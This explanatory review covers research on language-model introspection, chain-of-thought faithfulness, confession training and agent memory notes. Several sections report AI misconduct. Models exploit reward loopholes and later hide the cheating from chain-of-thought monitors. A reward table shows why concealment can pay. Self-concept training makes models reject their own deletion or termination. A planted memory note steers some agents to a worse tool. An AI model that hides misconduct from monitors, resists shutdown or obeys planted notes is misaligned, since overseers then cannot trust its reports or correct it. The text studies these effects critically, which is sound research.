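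In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly adjusted to the change. The researchers suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then work out the property it was asked to predict.

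The network could run such a simulation only for short answers, and the models did fail on longer ones. When they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether a user's hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers, which matters more for trust. Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

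Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A model may predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely. A fairer comparison would be with a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

They therefore compared 21 open models, including such near-twins, on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. For sentences S₁ and S₂, they measured a model's actual preference as

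log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured its preference between the possible replies. If models introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, though, they matched the model's own probabilities no better than other models'. A model's stated preferences also agreed only weakly with the preferences implied by its probabilities. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was around 0.25. It equals (a − e) / (1 − e), where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If both methods picked the grammatical sentence 90%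 of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a κ of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 86.5%.

These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly without it, so the two results are compatible. Training may create an ability that ordinary models lack. But some of the advantage that Binder and colleagues measured could still come from differences between their models. The experiment with changed behaviour partly addresses this objection, because it compares a model's predictions with its own old and new behaviour. A stronger test would train a nearly identical model to predict the same model.

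Some of a model's states can be hard for it to detect. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A token with probability p at the normal setting, T = 1, has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, raising T to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after writing a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. This is a hard test because the software applies the setting after the network has computed its probabilities.

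### Putting a concept into the network

Researchers can also plant a known state in a model and ask about it. While a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers v that represents bread. He then added it to the activations h in one layer while the model answered a different question:

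new h = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models reported one. The same injections didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result. In some failed trials, the model denied noticing a concept that had affected its text. With "ocean" injected, for example, it said it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

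The experiment can verify only that the model detected the concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intrusive or emotional, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was true. The model did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the set-up. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

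Lindsey also tested what models say about their past intentions. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own choice. Its claim about what it had meant to say therefore depended on both earlier activations and the visible text. The claim was false, since Lindsey had supplied the word. A report can thus depend on an internal state and still mislead people about why something happened.

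In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. The model seems to have detected an anomaly and filled in a common, concrete word, because if it had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept.

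They also checked whether an injection made the model say yes to similar questions. At many layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in another model as often as in itself. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect. Still, much of what it said under injection was plainly untrue.

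Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect an injection into their activations or just an unusual situation. The researchers added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

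Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. The models could have solved this task by reading the sentences. A simple classifier given only the input text, before the network had processed it, predicted the labels as well as the models did. In another version, the labels had no connection to the text's meaning, and the models' accuracy dropped almost to that of always giving the most common answer.

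*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined which parts of a network cause it to detect injections. In Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, some components respond to injections in many different directions and suppress other components that normally produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results. This mechanism is more specific than a general tendency to say yes, but it may still detect only that activity is unusual, as Singh and colleagues suspect. That would not show a user that the chatbot's advice followed her wishes.

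The open model OLMo's ability to detect injections depended on how it was trained. A version that had only learned to imitate example answers reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, its rate of reporting injections was 14.4 points higher with an injection than without one. After training to imitate only the better answers, the rate was 13.5 points lower with an injection. Training on diaries also works by imitation, so it may not create this ability, although these experiments didn't test it.

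Training can also hide the ability. Suppressing the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model that says it detects nothing may therefore be repeating a denial it learned in training.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought, which reads like a record of how a model reached its answer, is faithful if it includes the considerations that actually determined the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which models saw examples where the correct option always came first. The models became more likely to choose the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons.

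*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

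Some answers change by chance, so the rate at which a model acknowledges hints needs a correction. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to C with the hint, but 5 would have switched to C anyway. If the model mentions the hint in 10 cases, it has acknowledged 10 of about 25 real effects, or 40%. Chen and colleagues made a correction of this kind, so random answer changes don't explain the low rates.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" also describes training models on tasks with a deliberate loophole, where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six set-ups, their chain of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time, so someone checking the chain of thought for cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

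The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but the survey from 2026 still reports that models acknowledge hints in only a minority of their reasoning. In Nisbett and Wilson's classic experiments, which the survey cites, people similarly gave confident reasons for their choices that were not the real causes. A hint might change a model's answer without producing a written step, as the order of Ana's message could have done, so an omission doesn't show that the model is hiding something.

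A model's written reasoning may be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks too difficult to complete without writing out the steps. The models had trouble hiding what they were doing unless they had considerable help. Reading the chain of thought is therefore better for finding a complicated plan than a small bias.

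### Stated traits and conduct

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models' general descriptions of their own character match their behavior. They gave models personality questionnaires like those psychologists give to people, then measured traits such as risk-taking and sycophancy in behavioral tasks. Training as an assistant made the models' questionnaire answers more stable, but the answers did not reliably predict behavior. Instructing models to adopt a certain personality changed their answers as intended but had little consistent effect on how they behaved in the tasks.

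The models' self-descriptions were thus coherent in the sense of being stable, but they often didn't fit what the models did.

Even stable self-descriptions may depend on the wording of the question. Šekrst, whose small OLMo 2 model described a human day in its diary, found that the model's denial of consciousness was just as easy to change. When the question also required a one-word answer without hedging, denials fell from 23 to 15 out of 25, and nine answers claimed consciousness. In a larger set of questions about inner life, the model denied having one in 58.8% of its answers, and in 92.0% when the prompt first stated that it had none.

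Removing the markers that show whose turn it is to speak had an even broader effect, reducing the share of answers in which the model referred to itself as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. The self-description therefore seems to belong to the assistant's role in a chat.

Šekrst traced the contradictions to separate stages of training. The model learned the wording of its denials from example dialogues. Later training reduced its claims of an inner life from 25.2% to 8.0% when it was asked directly, but over the same stages, its claims of consciousness when told to ignore its guidelines rose from 3 to 19 out of 25. The people who choose between answers in such training cannot see the model's internal states, so the process would not reveal a false denial or a false claim of consciousness.

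A model's self-description can also shape its choices instead of reporting them. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They taught each account through 1,200 short dialogues, and another model checked that none of these expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

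Hao and Ho then asked the models whether they would approve various changes. Versions that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Versions that identified with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often, while those that identified with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often. The models' resistance to most other changes fell.

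The accounts also affected how the models treated copies and successors. Versions that identified with their weights approved their replacement by an identical copy in 74% of answers and by an unrelated model in 18%. When asked how to configure a more capable successor, the original models chose to make it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so 43% to 48% of the time, even though they could have chosen a successor that followed the operator.

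After this training, the models' descriptions and choices fit together better. Five incompatible descriptions all had this effect, so it is not evidence that the models had discovered what they were. The choices were only answers to multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Han and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since a model's stated preferences may change without a matching change in what it does.

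### Training models to admit faults

Developers can train a model to give truer reports instead of waiting for the ability to emerge. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward. In their training conversations, the model gave a wrong answer to a factual question, a user asked about it, and the model admitted the mistake.

The researchers then tested the models on a very different problem. They instructed a model to carry out a task for a user while secretly pursuing a harmful second objective, then questioned it. The untrained model lied, so questioning it detected no hidden objectives (an F1 score of 0). After training, the score was 0.98. The trained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of their objectives, depending on the test, even under strong pressure to keep them secret.

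Honesty about wrong trivia answers carried over to hidden plans, which are a very different case. But the model could read the secret objective in its instructions. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model more likely to reveal what it can read, but not that a model could report a bias that training had left in its weights and that no text described.

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its normal answer (*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025). In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and reports whether it followed them. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

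The researchers tested the confessions in situations unlike those in training, including ones that tempted the model to invent facts, break instructions or exploit a faulty scoring program. The model often admitted faults that its main answer had concealed, and training improved its honesty modestly. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it didn't misbehave. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have kept silent about 22% of its misconduct (4.4 / 20).

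OpenAI found that many missed confessions happened because the model didn't realise it had done anything wrong. Making a model more willing to confess won't fix those cases. Confessions also reveal misconduct only after it has happened, and they help only if somebody reads them and acts on them.

### When rewards teach concealment

Rewarding a model for reflections that look good can improve what it writes without improving its conduct. If a developer gives high scores to reasoning that expresses honest intentions and low scores to reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat, the model can raise its score by leaving the plan out of its reasoning and still cheat.

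The next table shows this with invented numbers. Cheating earns one extra point for the answer. In the first scheme, the model loses three points if it admits cheating or the judge detects it. The judge detects 20% of hidden cases. In the second scheme, the answer keeps its reward, and the report earns one point unless the judge catches a lie in it.

| What the model does | Penalty for cheating that comes to light | Separate reward for an honest report |
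|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cheat and says so | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cheats and hides it | 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

With the penalty, training favours hidden cheating. Honest work would earn the most reward only if the judge caught more than a third of hidden cases. With the separate reward, admitting to cheating earns more than lying about it, as long as the judge catches some lies. But cheating still earns more than honest work, so this scheme can make reports more truthful without improving conduct. It also fails if the judge gives higher scores to reports that merely sound honest.

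In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe how a reasoning model that OpenAI was training to write programs learned to hide its cheating. The model sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem, and its chain of thought often stated this plan. When the researchers used another model to penalise such thoughts, some of the cheating stopped at first. With continued training, the model went on cheating but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. The researchers recommend against penalising the chain of thought in this way, even if this means giving up some immediate improvement.

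The same risk applies to diaries and letters about a model's character. If developers keep only those that sound humble and caring, they train the model to sound that way. To reward truth instead, they would have to compare each diary or letter with a record of what the model did.

In 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. Reward pressure is one possible cause, but a capable model may also need fewer written steps for the same task. Either way, people who read the model's reasoning have less evidence for checking what it says about itself.

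## Notes that agents write for their later sessions

A chain of thought usually disappears when a task ends, but notes that a model saves for later stay in a file that people can open. Such notes matter most for agents, which may work on a task for many sessions. Agents are models that act through tools over many steps, for example by running programs or using a website.

### Failure, lesson, retry

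In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had agents learn from failure without updating their weights. After a failed attempt, the agent reads a record of what it did and writes a lesson. The software then resets the task, puts the last one to three lessons into the context, and lets the agent try again.

In one of their examples, an agent in a text-based simulation of a house has to examine a mug with a desk lamp:

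1. Failure. The agent finds a mug on desk 1, next to a desk lamp, and picks it up. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries twice to use one. The simulation replies "Nothing happens."
2. Lesson. The agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it will go there first.
3. Retry. The agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

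The diagnosis in the lesson was wrong. On the retry, the agent again took the mug first and still succeeded, probably because it had written down where the lamp was.

Agents with such notes completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of agents that retried without notes. They also had outside help from the simulation, which signalled when a task was complete, and from a hand-written rule, which triggered a reflection when an agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. On questions about Wikipedia articles, where the agent was told whether each answer was right, written lessons raised accuracy by eight points more than showing the agent its last attempt.

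Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of reflection and the success signal separately on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them without either. When it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures, it solved 68%. Reflection without tests lowered the figure to 52%, and tests without reflection left it at 60%. Each difference is only four problems, but the pattern fits the experiments on revision within one answer, where models without an outside signal often introduced errors into correct work. Although the model wrote these tests itself, running them gave it information it could not get by rereading its code.

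Bad tests can mislead the agent. On another set of programming problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the method lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. On a simulated shopping website, the agents' notes were unhelpful, and the researchers stopped after four trials without improvement.

*Generative Agents* (2023) used notes for a different purpose, to help 25 agents in a simulated town behave believably. Each agent kept a record of its experiences and from time to time summarised related entries in a reflection. Du gives the example "Klaus has been eating alone and seems withdrawn." The software chose which memories to put back into the context by scoring how recent, relevant and important they were, and the model itself rated their importance. The researchers evaluated whether the agents behaved believably. A false reflection about Klaus can be as believable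 as a true one, so this result is weak evidence about whether notes make an agent more accurate.

### Notes that lose their content

Notes need maintenance as they grow, but a model can lose useful information when it condenses them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model rewrote all its notes after every task. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the model's accuracy on tasks in simulated apps was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

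Their remedy is to store notes as separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or did harm. The model proposes additions and corrections, and an ordinary program merges them, so one bad rewrite cannot erase the other notes. When the model could see whether its code ran successfully, these notes raised its average score on the app tasks from 42.4% to 57.2%. Also giving it the correct answers raised the score only slightly more, to 59.4%.

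Keeping notes helped less reliably when the model got no feedback on its answers. When it labelled terms in financial documents without being told the correct labels, notes lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. With that feedback, notes raised accuracy to 76.7%. On financial calculations, however, notes helped even when the model wasn't told the correct answers.

### How a wrong lesson persists

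A wrong lesson in an agent's notes can keep the agent from having the experience that would correct it. In Du's example, an agent concludes that a certain request to a piece of software always fails, so it never tries the request again and never finds out that it works.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) re-examined records of Reflexion agents based on GPT-3.5 and found that wrong lessons persisted even when the agent had the correct information. In 16 of the 50 household tasks that had required a lesson, at least half of the later lessons were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from these tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. Although the simulation restated the task each time, the agent wrote 14 lessons about a tomato and a microwave, which were consistent with one another but all wrong.

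To test whether the notes had hurt the agent's performance, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had previously taken it seven and eight. It did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original agent eventually solved those 14, so it is unclear whether the notes did harm there. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, always named the right object in its lessons but solved only the same two tasks.

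Some better models still have the problem. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 recent models on recurring jobs that either of two tools could do. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from this run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool.

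The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson, and 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced it. The lesson added no evidence to what was already in the log and the report of the last run. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was to be expected and was not evidence that the choice had been wrong.

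Some of these choices are defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The effect was about 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 points when it didn't. Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge a decision by what was known beforehand lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving the same instruction after successes and failures, with the option of writing that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

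Errors can also spread through records of past work that contain no written lessons. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that used their earlier solutions as examples for similar tasks. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under different rules for what to store.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
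|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What passes a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents with a fixed memory, because they copied their own mistakes. Storing only what a language model approved helped a great deal with medical records, but in driving, agents that did this still did worse than those with a fixed memory. Storing only what passed a check against the right answer worked best in all three cases, but agents rarely have the right answer when they are at work.

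Deleting a wrong note may not remove its influence. Suppose the café chatbot has saved the note "Café leases are usually affordable" and therefore advises a baker to sign. If the note is deleted and the chatbot later reviews its past advice for useful patterns, it may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their evidence is an association between older and newer rules, which doesn't prove that the older rules caused the newer ones.

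One proposal is to keep the records of past tasks but write fresh guidance for each new task and discard it afterwards. This worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and test. On simulated science tasks, for example, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 30.6% of the time with temporary guidance, 20.0% with records alone and 7.2% with records and stored rules. The method also uses past results to choose which kind of guidance to write, so discarding the guidance may not account for the whole gain.

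In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent's store of notes became 99% false without any attacker. After the start, the agent itself wrote every false record, based on what it had read in the store. Taking the majority view among its notes would not have helped, since most of them repeated the error.

An agent may follow a false note even when it can work out the truth. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. Given a sum that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised that the correct answer was 61 but still answered 122. As a remedy, *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes storing several possible explanations with probabilities instead of one conclusion, so the agent has a reason to test the alternatives.

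### Agents that review their own memory

Developers now sell agents that maintain their own notes. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an Anthropic tool that lets a model create, read, update and delete memory files. In 2026 the company added a feature called dreaming, which is available as a research preview according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams* (2026), a user's notes on the feature, Claude reviews past sessions, merges duplicate memory entries, replaces outdated or contradicted ones and adds new insights. It writes the result to a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged, so a person can compare the two before adopting the new one.

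Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, seems to have a similar feature with less oversight. In *How Claude Dreams*, a developer who examined the tool describes a background agent that merges and corrects memories, then writes them back to disk. Users see the agent only if they check the list of background tasks.

Anthropic (2026) describes dreaming as a process that "verifies and enriches memory between sessions", but this description isn't evidence that dreaming makes notes more accurate. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of agents the same notes and tasks, letting only one group review its memory, and counting the false entries in both.

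Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did make comparisons of this kind, although they tested the notes rather than the review. They left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours. The software reset the agents' context every hour but kept the files in which they recorded events and techniques, such as how to jump onto high platforms. Afterwards, the agents generally did better than newcomers on four measurable tasks. Removing the entries about a technique made the agents worse at the task that required it, while removing a false belief from the notes improved performance.

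The agents sometimes corrected their notes. One had recorded that a rock could not be placed on the ground, but later tried again from a greater height and succeeded. The agents rarely deleted anything, though, and their files grew steadily.

### Long conversations between copies of a model

A model's own text can also accumulate within a single long session. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on 200 conversations of 30 turns in which Claude Opus 4 talked freely with a copy of itself. The conversations tended to move from greetings to questions about consciousness, and then to gratitude and spiritual themes. By the end, some consisted largely of single words and symbols, and one contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The company had not trained the model to do this. Something similar happened within 50 turns in about 13% of safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role.

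When the models could end a conversation with a copy of themselves, they did so after about seven turns on average. According to the report, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, conversations that ended naturally also covered consciousness and gratitude, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. The extreme endings may therefore have occurred partly because the researchers kept the conversations going.

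Anthropic then asked Claude to interpret the transcripts. Claude viewed them favourably and concluded that such conversations should continue. A model that shares the speakers' inclinations may not be a good judge of whether they have drifted.

The observations don't show why the drift happens. Each message may echo the last one and add a little enthusiasm, or training may have given Claude a character that turns to these subjects when it has nothing else to do. Researchers could compare conversations of the same length between two Claudes, between Claude and another company's model, and between Claude and a person. If the drift appeared only between two Claudes, echoing between similar speakers would be the more likely cause. The answer matters for developers who train models on self-conversations, since they could train the drift into a model's weights.

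### What readable notes offer

Ana can read, correct or delete a note that the café chatbot has saved, but she cannot do the same with what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that readable notes also let people remove private or outdated information selectively. But this helps only if somebody reads the notes, and few people will check files that an agent adds to every hour.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that systems that learn through reflection are good at updating their memory but bad at checking it. A note that was true when the agent wrote it may have become false since, for example because a landlord lowered the rent. Developers could make checking easier by storing each note with its date, the evidence for it and a list of later notes that drew on it. When Ana deletes a note, she could then see which others to check.

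Someone else may also plant a note. Nakayashiki tested this with an entry that told the agent, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool first. Seven of the 11 models almost completely ignored it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool more than half the time because of it. Kimi K3 never followed the planted entry, but after a chance failure, the lesson it wrote itself still led it to choose the worse tool in 12.5% of cases.
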